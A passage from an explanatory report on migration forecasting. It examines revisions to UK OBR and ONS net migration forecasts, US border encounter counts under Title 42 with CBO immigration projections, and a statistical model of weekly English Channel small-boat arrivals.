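The same March 2024 forecast included scenarios with net migration 200,000 higher or lower in the medium term. The low scenario settled at 115,000 in 2028–29, but net migration was already below that in the year to June 2026. The OBR gave no probability for either scenario. Adding and subtracting the average past error of 170,000 gives a rough range of 60,000 to 400,000 around the forecast of 230,000 for the year to mid-2031.

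### Policy changes that left the forecast unchanged

The IFS thinks the link to the ONS projections made the OBR's forecasts less accurate, because those projections don't directly account for recent policy changes. Its main example is the restriction on students announced in May 2023. The Home Office expected the restriction to cut net migration by about 100,000 a year over its first two full years, 2024–25 and 2025–26, and by 28,000 a year over the next three. Yet the OBR's forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2028 were the same in November 2023 as in March.

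The OBR's explanation was that recent migration data had offset the policy's effect. It gave a similar explanation in November 2025, when fewer expected work visas and higher stay rates cancelled out and left its net migration forecast unchanged. The IFS is probably right that the forecasts missed part of the effect of policy, because it would be a strange coincidence if large changes in both directions had all been offset almost exactly. Each judgement may still have been reasonable, and the IFS accepts that outsiders can't test them one by one.

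It recommends that the OBR extend the stay-rate model to all five years and publish the effect of each policy separately. The OBR used the model for the whole period in March 2026, after the ONS changed its figures for British emigration. In October, the final year of the OBR's forecast matched the ONS projection again.

### Forecast errors and revisions of the past

Part of what looks like forecast error comes from the ONS changing its mind about years that have already ended. The two can be separated:

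latest estimate − forecast = (first estimate − forecast) + (latest estimate − first estimate)

The first bracket is the error measured against the first published estimate, and the second is the later revision. The ONS first put net migration in 2022 at about 610,000. It raised this to 745,000 by the end of 2023, and the estimate now stands at 891,000. A forecast of 500,000 would have been off by 110,000 on the first estimate, but it would be off by 391,000 today, and 281,000 of that is revision. A forecast that matched the first estimate exactly would now be off by the same 281,000.

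The revision for 2024 was downward instead, from about 430,000 to 331,000 within a year. A forecast of 330,000 would have been about 100,000 below the first estimate but only 1,000 below the revised one.

Revisions to past estimates also affect forecasts. The IFS traces the OBR's forecast cut between November 2025 and March 2026 to the ONS, which had raised its estimates of recent British emigration by 50,000 a year. LBC instead reported that more British people were leaving. Because the OBR carried the higher estimate forward, about 50,000 of the November forecast's error of 185,000 reflects the ONS revision. The remaining 135,000 is close to the error from repeating the previous year's figure.

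The forecast from a stay-rate model also depends on whether the ONS revises arrivals or departures. If the ONS finds that more people arrived in 2022, the forecast for departures should rise, because some of those people will leave later. If it finds that fewer people left, the stay rate was higher than the forecaster thought, and the forecast for departures should probably fall. Both revisions raise net migration for 2022, but they move the forecast for 2026 in opposite directions.

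Employment in 2024–25 was higher than the OBR had forecast, partly because of the unexpected surge in migration. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes some of that surprise to ONS revisions but does not estimate how much.

The latest figure of 77,000 is provisional. The ONS warns that the part covering British citizens is especially uncertain, because it lacked new data on them and had to project their migration over 15 months, longer than usual. The October forecast's error of 43,000 is smaller than the revision for either 2022 or 2024, so another revision could easily shrink or double it.

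### Is the long-run level easier to forecast?

The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the British government, and the Migration Observatory, a research group at the University of Oxford, have argued for paying more attention to the level at which net migration settles than to the figure for any one year. The argument follows from the stay-rate equation. If arrivals on each visa stay constant at A_k and a share L_k of them remains for good, visa holders' net migration settles at

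N* = Σ_k A_k × L_k

In the example above, this is 300,000 × 0.5 = 150,000. The surge moves net migration to 450,000 and then to zero without changing the level. The level matters more for planning housing or pensions, which depend on how many people stay over decades. The IFS credits the method to Hall, Manning and Sumption's *Projecting UK net migration* (2023). Alan Manning had earlier chaired the committee, and Madeleine Sumption has directed the Observatory.

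Events since then support part of the argument. The peak of 891,000 did not last, and plans that assumed it would were badly wrong. By the same reasoning, 77,000 may not last either.

However, the official estimates of the long-run level have been unstable. The ONS raised its assumption from 245,000 to 315,000 in January 2024 and to 340,000 a year later, then cut it to 230,000 in April 2026. The assumption rose and fell with the yearly figures, although a long-run level is not supposed to depend on such swings.

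The cause is how the ONS sets its assumption about future net migration, which combines the views of an expert panel with an average of past net migration. In January 2024 it used the average for the ten years to mid-2023, which included part of the surge. In April 2026 it used 2013 to 2025 but left out 2022, 2023 and 2024. Leaving out unusual observations is one of the standard treatments for the pandemic year, and here it lowered the average to 230,000. The average would have been between about 330,000 and 340,000 if the ONS had included the omitted years, when net migration was 891,000 in 2022, between 800,000 and 900,000 in 2023, and 331,000 in 2024. The experts' average forecast for 2030 was lower than either average, at 186,000.

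Stay rates are a better way to estimate the level. If three-quarters of the latest arrivals came from outside the EU, as in 2025, they numbered about 550,000. The ONS puts net migration from outside the EU at 258,000, so about 290,000 people must have left, or 53 per cent of arrivals. Those who left were largely from the much bigger groups that arrived in earlier years, and departures should fall as those groups shrink. How far they fall depends on the share of new arrivals who eventually leave.

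The OBR's rates, weighted by the mix of visas in 2025, imply that about 35 per cent of arrivals leave within six years. A larger share of past arrivals left. Of people who received a visa or claimed asylum in 2019, 57 per cent had no right to be in the country five years later, according to Home Office figures cited by the IFS. For 2020, an unusual year, the share was 45 per cent. The last column below assumes that the net outflow of British citizens stays at 137,000 and that of EU citizens falls to zero.

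| Share of non-EU arrivals who leave | Non-EU net migration | Total net migration |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (OBR rates) | 358,000 | 221,000 |
| 45% (as for 2020 arrivals) | 303,000 | 166,000 |
| 57% (as for 2019 arrivals) | 237,000 | 100,000 |

These figures are rough because Home Office data may include people whose visas are too short to make them long-term migrants, which would exaggerate the share who leave, and the OBR's six-year rates miss anyone who leaves later. With the same number of arrivals, net migration could range from 100,000 to 220,000 depending on how long people stay. The OBR's 230,000 is slightly above that range, so it depends on recent arrivals continuing to stay longer than earlier ones did.

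The OBR instead attributes its forecast rise in net migration, from 120,000 to 230,000, largely to smaller outflows of British and EU citizens. If the British outflow returned to 85,000 and the EU outflow to zero, this would add 97,000 to the latest net migration figure, bringing it to only 174,000. The rest of the increase would have to come from more arrivals or fewer departures among visa holders.

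Net migration in 2026 can't show which long-run level is right, because the stay-rate model predicts a low year after a surge. But the ONS reports that departures of people from outside the EU were broadly stable over the past year, while arrivals fell by more than 100,000. The latest drop in net migration therefore came mainly from fewer people arriving. If arrivals stay lower, the long-run level will fall too, by about 65,000 for every 100,000 fewer arrivals at the OBR's stay rates.

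More evidence on stay rates will come in 2027 and 2028, when people who arrived in 2022 and 2023 reach their fifth year. That is also when many of them would have expected to qualify for permanent residence. Ferguson reports that the home secretary has proposed raising the usual wait from five years to ten, and to as many as 15 for people on health and care visas. The OBR left the proposal out of its October forecast because the details were too uncertain.

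## The US border with Mexico: a health order that changed what the count meant

Britain's migration figures shifted partly because statisticians changed their method. On the US border with Mexico, agents still recorded every stop, but a health order changed how often they stopped the same person. In fiscal 2021 (October 2020 to September 2021), the Border Patrol recorded 1.66 million encounters between official crossing points. That was the highest total on record at the time and almost twice the fiscal 2019 figure, but the number of different people stopped rose much less.

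### Why expulsion led to more attempts

In March 2020 the US government invoked Title 42, the public health section of federal law, to expel people who crossed the border without permission. Agents sent most of them back to Mexico within hours, and the order stayed in force until 11 May 2023. Under ordinary immigration law (Title 8), people formally processed by agents face a five-year bar on re-entry and may go to prison if caught again, as the Migration Policy Institute's *Title 42 Postmortem* explains. Expulsion carried neither penalty, so people could try again at once.

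Suppose agents stop N people, and each person stopped tries again, and meets an agent again, with probability r. The total number of encounters is then

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

A thousand people produce 1,111 encounters when r = 0.1 and 1,429 when r = 0.3, a 29 per cent increase in encounters with no increase in people. In this formula r is also the share of encounters that are repeats, so multiplying encounters by 1 − r gives the number of people.

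The table applies this to the Border Patrol's official repeat rates. The encounter counts come from Pew Research Center's *Monthly migrant encounters at the U.S.-Mexico border have slowed to a trickle*. The repeat rates come from USAFacts' *Border recidivism*, except the 2017 rate, which comes from TRAC (2022), a research centre at Syracuse University.

| Fiscal year | Encounters | Official repeat rate | Implied number of people |
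|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 331,000 | 14% | 285,000 |
| 2017 | 304,000 | 10% | 274,000 |
| 2019 | 852,000 | 7% | 792,000 |
| 2020 | 401,000 | 26% | 296,000 |
| 2021 | 1,659,000 | 27% | 1,211,000 |

Between 2019 and 2021, encounters rose by 95 per cent, but the implied number of people rose by 53 per cent. Repeats account for almost half of the extra encounters.

The answer depends on what counts as a repeat. Big Bend Sentinel's *CBP sees slight drop in crossing numbers last month* (2021) reports a measure from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, that counts an encounter as a repeat if the same person was also encountered in the previous 12 months. On that measure, the repeat share was 25 per cent in August 2021, compared with an average of 14 per cent from 2014 to 2019. That rise inflates encounters by 15 per cent, whereas the rise from 7 to 27 per cent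 in the table inflates them by 27 per cent.

CBP's direct count of individuals shows a smaller rise than the official repeat rates imply. According to Axios' *July saw highest number of illegal border crossings in 21 years* (2021), CBP detained 845,307 different people in the ten months to July 2021, only 6 per cent more than in the same period of 2019. Applying the repeat rates to Border Patrol encounters for those months gives a rise of 32 per cent. The two figures don't cover quite the same people. CBP's count must include people stopped at official crossings, because its 2019 figure exceeds the Border Patrol's total encounters for that period.

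The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to try again, although TRAC found one person with 81 previous apprehensions. If half the people never try again and the other half do so with probability 0.5, 25 per cent of people have more than one encounter, but 33 per cent of encounters are repeats. TRAC quotes the Border Patrol as defining its rate as a share of individuals. If that is the definition used, the last column of the table is probably too high for 2020 and 2021.

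### Did the order cause the repeats?

Nearly half of the people processed under Title 42 in fiscal 2021 had tried to cross before, compared with 3 per cent of those processed under Title 8, according to Border Patrol data reported by Good Morning America. This comparison exaggerates the order's effect on repeat crossings. Agents expelled mostly single adults, who are more likely to try again under any rules. Many people processed under Title 8 stayed in the United States and so had no reason to cross again.

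TRAC disputes that the order raised repeat attempts. It obtained records of 1.24 million apprehensions under Title 42 up to September 2021 and searched two decades of data for earlier apprehensions of the same people. In the first six weeks of the order, 58 per cent of those apprehended had a previous apprehension, compared with 52 per cent in September 2021. The share with three or more was 22 per cent in both periods.

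A twenty-year search is a crude test, because it counts a man first caught in 2005 as a repeat crosser in April 2020. September 2021 was also an unusual final month. Expulsions jumped, probably because agents expelled large numbers of Haitians, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Year in Review*. Few of them are likely to have had earlier US apprehensions. For June 2021, TRAC's own monthly data show 27 per cent with three or more.

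TRAC has stronger evidence from Mexican adults travelling without children. Their share with three or more earlier apprehensions rose only from 28 to 31 per cent, which was within the usual monthly variation. TRAC also cites a 2017 government audit that found true repeat rates to be about twice the official ones, partly because the Border Patrol's calculation included people who had never left the country. The order probably raised repeat attempts, but by less than the reported rise from 7 to 27 per cent.

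The official rates compiled by USAFacts end in 2021, so they don't show how far repeat encounters fell after the order ended. There is indirect evidence of a fall from WOLA, a group that researches and campaigns on Latin America. It reports in *Five migration and security trends at the U.S.-Mexico border* that single adults' share of encounters shrank after May 2023, while the share of children and families grew.

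### The dispute over spring 2021

Encounters rose steeply in early 2021, as Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president. On 23 March the Washington Post published an analysis by the political scientist Tom Wong and two doctoral students, Gabriel De Roche and Jesus Rojas Venzor. A release archived by The American Presidency Project (2021) quotes the original version as finding "no crisis or surge that can be attributed to Biden administration policies". The revised version, Good Authority's *The migrant surge at the U.S. southern border*, finds "no clear evidence" that those policies caused the overall increase.

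Wong and his co-authors used CBP's monthly figures from 2012 to February 2021. They added up the encounters for each calendar month across fiscal years 2012 to 2020 and found a rise from January to May, followed by a fall in the summer heat. Encounters rose 28 per cent between January and February 2021, slightly less than the 31 per cent rise between the same months of 2019. They attributed the part of the rise that was not seasonal to people whom the pandemic had delayed. They observed that the first five months of fiscal 2021 looked like those of 2019 plus the gap between 2019 and 2020. They expected encounters to fall in June and July.

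The Center for Immigration Studies (2021), a think tank that favours lower immigration, replied with figures for children and families only. The number of children and families more than doubled between January and February 2021, from 12,758 to 28,242. Between the same months, it rose by 48 per cent in 2019 and hardly changed in 2016, 2018 or 2020. The think tank also asked why delayed migrants would all have appeared just after the inauguration. Wong and his co-authors had already conceded that the rise in unaccompanied children seemed to be more than seasonal.

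Neither account fits the dates well. Border Patrol encounters rose every month from April to December 2020, from 16,000 to 71,000, so much of the increase came before Biden took office. The delayed-demand calculation takes the drop of 107,000 encounters between the first five months of fiscal 2019 and those of fiscal 2020, and adds it to the 2019 figure. The total is within 2 per cent of the 2021 figure, but the five months of fiscal 2020 ended in February 2020, before the border closed, so the pandemic can't have delayed the people missing from them.

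Data from the next months weakened the seasonal account. Encounters rose by 73 per cent between February and March 2021, compared with a previous high of 46 per cent between those months since 2000. They then rose from 173,000 in May to 179,000 in June and 201,000 in July. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Homeland Security officials had also publicly predicted a summer decline.

A simple seasonal forecast for July 2021 would have been 67,000 too low. From 2012 to 2020, the median ratio of July to May encounters was 0.78, which gives 134,000 for July when applied to May 2021. Repeating May's figure would have been only 28,000 too low. The ratio had varied between 0.54 and 1.79 over those nine years, so a range based on those extremes would have run from about 94,000 to 308,000 and included the outcome. Adding up the years hid this variation and gave the busiest year the most influence,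 with 2019 alone supplying almost a third of all May encounters.

Encounters fell between May and June in seven of those nine years and in 19 of the 21 years from 2000 to 2020, so a longer record would have made the seasonal forecast look safer. In the two exceptions, 2017 and 2020, the count was recovering from a sudden drop. In 2021 it was again recovering from a collapse, so those two years were a better guide than the average.

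The delayed-demand idea fits better when we count people instead of encounters. For the whole fiscal year, the same sum (2019 plus the gap between 2019 and 2020) predicts 1.30 million encounters in 2021, but 1.66 million were recorded. Using the implied numbers of people, it predicts 1.29 million, close to the implied 1.21 million for 2021. The closer match may be luck, because 2019 was an unusually busy year and part of the gap came before the pandemic. Still, a forecaster who judged the idea by encounters alone would have rejected it too quickly.

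The old seasonal pattern did not return quickly. In 2023 the busiest month was December, and a Migration Policy Institute analyst said in WORLD's *What's behind the latest border surge?* that seasonality had in some ways "gone out the window".

### What happened when the order ended

The government first planned to lift Title 42 in May 2022. In late March 2022, Homeland Security officials told reporters that staff were encountering about 7,100 migrants a day and said they expected more once the order ended, according to WOLA. A federal judge then blocked the plan. The officials' forecast was conditional on the order ending, which did not happen for another year.

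When the order did end, on 11 May 2023, encounters fell.

| Month, 2023 | Border Patrol encounters | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 183,921 | 6,100 |
| May | 171,382 | 5,500 |
| June | 99,538 | 3,300 |
| July | 132,642 | 4,300 |
| August | 181,054 | 5,800 |
| September | 218,763 | 7,300 |

A forecast that encounters would increase was wrong for June but right for September, when they were 19 per cent above their April level. A forecast that they would stay at their June level would have had a larger error, because it would have been 119,000 too low by September.

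The June fall has several possible explanations. New rules presumed people ineligible for asylum if they crossed between official crossing points or had passed through another country without seeking protection there. The five-year bar on re-entry applied again. At the same time, the government offered legal routes, including appointments at official crossings through a phone app called CBP One, and a programme for Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans. In fiscal 2024 these two routes accounted for about 45,000 appointments and 24,000 entries a month, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026). People who switched to these routes dropped out of the Border Patrol's count but still came to the United States.

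Others had hurried across before the deadline, which raised the count in early May and lowered it afterwards. Mexican enforcement may have kept people further south. The US border count doesn't separate people Mexico stopped from people who changed their minds, but Mexico's own encounter figures, which the US government's forecast already uses, would help.

Ending expulsions also lowered the count by itself. If the repeat rate fell from 27 back to 7 per cent, the same number of people would produce 22 per cent fewer encounters, about half of the 42 per cent drop between May and June. The true effect was probably smaller, because from January to April 2023 agents expelled only about half the people they stopped.

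All of these changes came within a few weeks, so we can't separate their effects using the June figure alone. The asylum rules and the legal routes were still in place in September, when encounters were higher than before the order ended, so lasting deterrence alone can't explain much of the June low. A temporary cause fits better, either people having crossed early or people waiting to see how the new rules worked. WORLD reported that experts attributed the later rise to migrants who had been waiting in Mexican border cities. The rules may still have kept the September figure lower than it would otherwise have been.

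Comparing peaks is also misleading because the repeat rate changed. Agents recorded 224,370 encounters in May 2022 and 249,740 in December 2023, an increase of 11 per cent. If the repeat rate was 27 per cent in the first month and 7 per cent in the second, the number of people encountered rose by 42 per cent.

### The fall since December 2023

Encounters were higher in December 2023 than in any other month on record, and by May 2024 they had halved to 118,000. In June Biden issued a proclamation suspending most entries at the southern border, and encounters fell to 56,000 in July. About two-thirds of the fall between December 2023 and December 2024 came before the proclamation, so simply comparing the two Decembers would greatly overstate its effect. Pew Research Center links the decline to policy changes in both the United States and Mexico.

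After returning to office in January 2025, Trump suspended all entries at the southern border, including those of asylum seekers, closed the legal routes and again required asylum applicants to wait in Mexico. Encounters fell from 47,000 in December 2024 to 8,000 in February 2025 and have stayed near that level. The Border Patrol recorded 237,538 encounters in fiscal 2025 and a preliminary 98,708 in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Reports Lowest Border Crossings in U.S. History for FY 2026* (2026). The October 2026 count was 8,288, according to Newsroom America's *CBP October Encounters Lowest Ever to Start a Fiscal Year, DHS Says* (2026).

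The government describes the fiscal 2026 total as 95 per cent below the yearly average under Biden. That average includes repeat encounters from the Title 42 years. Adjusting the average using the 2021 repeat rate, and the 2026 total using the 2019 rate, changes the fall only from 95 to 93 per cent. Repeats therefore can't account for a drop this large, although they matter when comparing 2019 with 2021. Evasion doesn't seem to explain the drop either. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget estimates for Congress, estimates that about 800,000 people entered without encountering an official in 2023, 300,000 in 2024 and 50,000 in 2025. It calls the 2025 figure very uncertain.

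Simple forecasts are accurate again for now. The table uses the count from the same month a year earlier as the forecast.

| Month | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 188,749 | 56,515 |
| October 2025 | 56,515 | 7,989 |
| October 2026 | 7,989 | 8,288 |

The last error is less than 4 per cent, but it comes from a year in which the main rules hardly changed. A model fitted only to the months since February 2025 would give a narrow range that holds only while those rules stay in place, and they may not. Gooding (2026) reports in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* that Trump has suggested a possible immigration deal with incoming Democratic lawmakers.

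### From encounters to net immigration

CBO also projects net immigration, which depends on much more than the border. In January 2025 it projected 2.0 million for that year, and a year later it cut the figure to 410,000. The last column below gives estimates from researchers at two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, published in December 2026 and reported by Gooding.

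| Net immigration | CBO, January 2025 | CBO, January 2026 | Brookings and AEI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.0 million | 410,000 | −260,000 to −70,000 |
| 2026 | 1.6 million | 570,000 | −890,000 to −340,000 |
| 2028–2030, total | 3.2 million | 2.9 million | |
| 2035 | 1.1 million | 1.2 million | |

About 90% of CBO's cut to its 2025 immigration estimate comes from a group it calls other foreign nationals, mainly people who entered illegally, people whom officials let in to await a hearing, and people who overstayed a visa. CBO had expected this group to grow by 1.1 million through migration and changes of status. It now estimates a fall of 360,000.

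Border Patrol encounters would have been a poor guide to that group even before 2025. CBO estimates that in 2024 officials released 540,000 people whom they had stopped between official crossings, and 960,000 at the crossings, where many had appointments. In 2025 those figures fell to 20,000 and 60,000. The largest inflow that year was the 260,000 people who overstayed a visa, and overstaying does not add to the encounter count. CBO based the 260,000 on 483,000 suspected overstays in fiscal 2024. It kept the 54 per cent that earlier data suggested would still be overstaying 20 months later, and assumed the same number for 2025.

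CBO's projections assume the laws and policies of September 2025, but its figures for later years hardly changed. CBO expects arrivals of other foreign nationals to return gradually to their long-run average. It also expects the small intake of students and temporary workers in 2025 to reduce later departures, as happened in Australia. It therefore projects that net immigration in this group will rise to 330,000 in 2030, then fall to about 170,000.

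Departures are harder to estimate. CBO assumes that tougher enforcement makes unauthorised migrants less likely to leave voluntarily, because returning would be difficult. It therefore cut its emigration rates by a quarter. Past figures are uncertain too. In January 2026 CBO lowered its estimate for 2024 by 500,000, mainly because of new information about people who had evaded officials.

For 2026, CBO's January projection is 910,000 above the top of the range in Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026). That gap is nine times the number of encounters the Border Patrol recorded in all of fiscal 2026, so even a perfect forecast of encounters would do little to narrow it. Brookings had almost another year of data, and its estimates may not cover exactly the same groups as CBO's.

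## Small boats in the English Channel: a weekly record that began in 2018

At the US border, one person could account for several encounters. Repeat attempts have less effect on the British count of people who cross the English Channel in small boats, because it excludes attempts that French police stop on the beach. The count covers people whom officials detect at sea or on landing, and people they find in Britain within 72 hours of a suspected crossing, according to the Home Office's *How many people come to the UK via illegal entry routes?* (2026).

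*Dynamic Count Models with Flexible Innovation Processes for Irregular Maritime Migration* (Zens and Bijak, 2025) uses 376 weeks of this series, from January 2018 to March 2025. The average was 413 arrivals a week, but the median was only 152, and the busiest week, in August 2022, had 3,564. The count was zero in 22 per cent of weeks. Yearly totals for the same period would give a forecaster only seven complete observations. The weekly counts provide many more, but they still cover only seven summers, and the way people reached Britain changed over that period.

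### Did the pandemic move people into boats?

openDemocracy, a British news site, gives the Home Office count for 2018 as 299. By 2022 the yearly count was 45,774. Part of the rise coincided with the pandemic. Edmunds and Edwards, in *Why are more small boats crossing the English Channel*, compared 4,343 arrivals in the first part of 2020 with 857 in the same period of 2019, and called the increase a direct consequence of disruption to the usual legal and illegal routes. The Home Office also thinks that the pandemic probably made entry by air or ferry less practical.

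Detections on other routes fell. In the year to September 2019, officials found 8,535 people in Britain soon after an illegal entry, many of whom had hidden in vehicles or on ferries. In the year to June 2026 they found 1,962. The drop of about 6,600 equals only a fifth of the increase in small-boat arrivals since 2018. But officials miss many people in lorries, and if they had been finding only one in five, a switch to boats could account for the whole increase. Nobody knows the true share, so the Home Office advises against comparing detections on different routes.

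The switch from lorries to boats seems to have started before the pandemic. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2024), a research network, says smugglers moved to boats in 2018, after France tightened security around lorries and the Channel Tunnel, and it treats Brexit and the pandemic as further causes. According to openDemocracy, the number of people stopped in lorries at the port and tunnel sites near Calais fell from 50,395 in 2016 to 6,078 in 2022. Those figures don't show how much of the fall came before March 2020.

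Crossings reached their record in 2022, after normal travel had resumed, which suggests that closed routes were not the main reason for the boats. The pandemic probably sped up a change that smugglers had already begun, and their new business continued after the travel restrictions ended. The resulting structural break has no clear date and is spread over perhaps three years.

### A model for weekly counts

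Zens and Bijak built their model to follow such changes without any data on their causes. If crossings are possible in week t, the number of arrivals y_t follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with expected value λ_t:

P(y_t = y) = λ_t^y e^(−λ_t) / y!

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value. With 400 expected arrivals it is 20, so the count would usually fall between 360 and 440. Channel counts vary much more than that from week to week, so the model also lets the expected value change. Its logarithm, the log intensity z_t, follows a random walk:

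λ_t = exp(z_t)

z_t = z_{t−1} + ε_t

Using logarithms makes the changes proportional. A shock of 0.5 multiplies the expected number of arrivals by 1.65, and a shock of −0.5 divides it by 1.65.

A week with no arrivals can mean two things. Perhaps hardly anyone was trying to cross, as in early 2018. Or many people were waiting, but storms, police or a shortage of boats kept them in France. The model therefore gives each week a probability π that crossings are possible at all, which makes the total probability of a zero

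P(y_t = 0) = (1 − π) + π e^(−λ_t)

This feature is called zero inflation. Zens and Bijak estimated π at 0.85 for the Channel. With that value and one expected arrival, the probability that a zero is an ordinary low count is 0.85 × 0.37 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.37), or 68 per cent. With five expected arrivals it is 4 per cent, and with several hundred it is almost zero. A zero from a week when crossings were impossible contains no information about the underlying intensity, so the model treats that week's count as missing. It classified most zeros before 2019 as low counts and most later ones as blocked weeks. High waves strongly predicted the blocked weeks.

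The Poisson assumption is doubtful because people arrive in boatloads. The average boat carried 7 people in 2018 and 65 in the year to June 2026, according to the Home Office. If ten boats of 65 people are expected and the number of boats varies as a Poisson count, the standard deviation of arrivals is 65 × √10, or about 206. The model's assumption implies √650, or about 25, so the rest of the variation is treated as change in the underlying intensity. The estimated intensity therefore nearly equals the latest count, and the central forecast for next week is close to this week's figure. A model that separated lasting change from passing noise, such as one stormy week or a few extra boats, might forecast better, but Zens and Bijak did not test one.

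### Letting the size of the shocks change

They compared four assumptions about the shocks ε_t. The simplest is a normal distribution with constant variance. Two others, a t distribution and a mixture of two normal distributions with different variances, allow more extreme shocks. Under all three, a large shock in one week doesn't help predict how large the next week's shock will be.

The fourth assumption is stochastic volatility, which lets the typical size of shocks rise and fall over time:

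ε_t ~ N(0, exp(h_t))

h_t = μ + φ (h_{t−1} − μ) + ξ_t

Here exp(h_t) is the variance of the shock in week t, μ is the usual level of h_t, φ measures how slowly h_t returns to that level, and ξ_t is a random change. Suppose the typical shock is 0.5, so that μ = ln(0.5²) = −1.39, and a turbulent spell doubles it to 1. If φ = 0.9 and there are no further random changes, the typical shock is still 0.70 after seven weeks and 0.54 after 20. With 500 arrivals in the latest week, a typical shock of 0.5 gives an 80 per cent range of about 260 to 950 for the next week, and a typical shock of 1 gives about 140 to 1,800.

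Most of the methods that economists used for 2020 required them to specify which months were abnormal, but this model does not. Because the log intensity is a random walk, the next forecast after a lasting rise starts from the higher count. Large surprises also raise the estimate of h_t, which widens the forecast range while the change is under way. But the model adapts only after a break has begun, so it predicts the first week of a surge no better than any other method.

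### The forecasting test

Zens and Bijak made 250 one-week-ahead forecasts, covering June 2020 to March 2025. They fitted each model to the 126 weeks before the forecast, so from about August 2022 the training data included no weeks from before the pandemic. They repeated the test on arrivals in Italy across the Mediterranean. That series starts in autumn 2015 and runs for 494 weeks, and each forecast used 244 weeks of training data.

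The scores cover only the weeks with arrivals, which were 222 of the 250 in the Channel and 247 in the Mediterranean. The log score in the table sums the logarithm of the probability each forecast gave to the actual count, so a figure closer to zero is better. The other columns show how often the count did not exceed the forecast's 95th and 99th percentiles.

| Shocks | Channel: log score | Within 95th | Within 99th | Mediterranean: log score | Within 95th | Within 99th |
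|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance | −1,726.1 | 91.4% | 97.3% | −2,144.4 | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Mixture of two normals | −1,724.8 | 91.9% | 97.3% | −2,135.9 | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| t distribution | −1,725.2 | 91.4% | 97.7% | −2,138.3 | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| Stochastic volatility | −1,721.4 | 93.2% | 98.6% | −2,121.4 | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Normal, every zero an ordinary count | −1,854.0 | 90.5% | 95.5% | −2,180.4 | 95.5% | 98.4% |

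For the Channel, the treatment of zeros mattered far more than the distribution of shocks. A model that treats every zero as an ordinary count can fit the data only if the intensity collapses and recovers within a fortnight, so it overestimates the size of normal shocks. Discarding the empty weeks gave a log score of −1,726.6, almost as good as modelling them.

The model with stochastic volatility scored best on both routes, but its lead in the Channel was small. On average, it assigned the actual weekly count there about 2 per cent more probability than the model with constant variance did. In the Mediterranean the gain was about 10 per cent.

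The evidence on high percentiles also comes from only a few weeks. With the stochastic volatility model, 15 weekly Channel counts exceeded the 95th percentile and 3 exceeded the 99th, compared with about 11 and 2 expected from a perfectly calibrated model. With the constant-variance model, 19 and 6 did. If the weeks are independent, a perfectly calibrated model would have 15 or more counts above its 95th percentile about one time in seven, and 19 or more about one time in 60. The constant-variance model probably set its 95th percentile too low, while the stochastic volatility model may have been well calibrated.

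No version predicted the number itself well. Point forecasts had a correlation of about 0.37 with outcomes in the Channel, so they accounted for roughly 14 per cent of the variation. The root mean square error was about 700 people, as large as the average count in an active week.

The correlation in the Mediterranean was also 0.37, although each forecast there had almost twice as much training data. The percentiles were more accurate, but the longer record may not be the reason. Fewer than 4 per cent of weeks in the Italian data had no arrivals. The size of shocks also varied more clearly, with a turbulent start to 2022 and a calm middle of the year, which gave a model with stochastic volatility more variation to capture.

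### Thresholds for next week

The model is best suited to estimating an upper limit that next week's arrivals will probably not exceed. The reception service in the earlier example planned for the 90th percentile. In the Channel test, arrivals stayed within that percentile in 88 per cent of active weeks. Zens and Bijak also suggest that when arrivals exceed a high percentile, other countries should automatically take in some of the people who have landed.

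These percentiles apply only to weeks when crossings are possible. If the chance of that is 85 per cent, arrivals should exceed the 95th percentile in 4.25 per cent of all weeks (0.85 × 5), or about once in 24 weeks instead of once in 20. In practice the chance varies, because blocked weeks cluster. The Independent's *More than 800 people cross Channel in single day* (2025) reports that nobody crossed between 15 November and 12 December 2025, and that 803 people crossed on 20 December.

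Weather forecasts could help here. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, already gives the Home Office a daily rating of how likely crossings are, which relies on forecast wave height (Home Office, *Small boat arrivals and the impact of crossing conditions*, 2025). Zens and Bijak left weather out partly because a forecaster would have to predict it as well. That objection is strong for forecasts three months ahead, but weaker for the next few days.

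Arrivals don't rise in proportion to good weather, though. The Met Office classes a day as "red" when it considers crossings likely or highly likely. The first four months of 2025 had 60 red days, more than double the number in earlier years, according to The Independent. Yet arrivals in the first five months were only 42 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Migration Observatory's *People crossing the English Channel in small boats* (2025). Smugglers may not have had enough boats or customers to use every calm day.

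### From next week to next year

The range of a random walk widens with the square root of the horizon, because the variances of the weekly shocks add up. With a typical shock of 0.5 and 500 arrivals in the latest week, the 80 per cent range k weeks ahead runs from 500 / F to 500 × F, where

F = exp(1.28 × 0.5 × √k)

This ignores the small Poisson variation and uncertainty about the shock size.

| Weeks ahead | F | 80% range for that week's arrivals |
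|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 260–950 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 140–1,800 |
| 13 | 10 | 50–5,000 |
| 52 | 102 | 5–51,000 |

The upper end for a single week, forecast a year ahead, is higher than any calendar-year total so far. The four-week row also applies after three blocked weeks, because the last informative count is then four weeks old.

Actual crossings have varied much less. The yearly total stayed between about 29,000 and 46,000 from 2021 to 2025, which suggests that something, such as the supply of boats or the number of people in northern France, brings the numbers back towards a typical level. If the log intensity keeps 95 per cent of its deviation from a long-run level each week and now stands at that level, the range for next week is the same as before. The range a year ahead is about 64 to 3,900, much closer to the counts Britain has seen. Zens and Bijak leave this kind of model to later work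 and expect it to change their policy conclusions only slightly. They are surely right for forecasts one week ahead, but the model makes a very large difference to a yearly budget.

The model also has no seasons. In August its median forecast for December is close to the August count.

### Yearly forecasts

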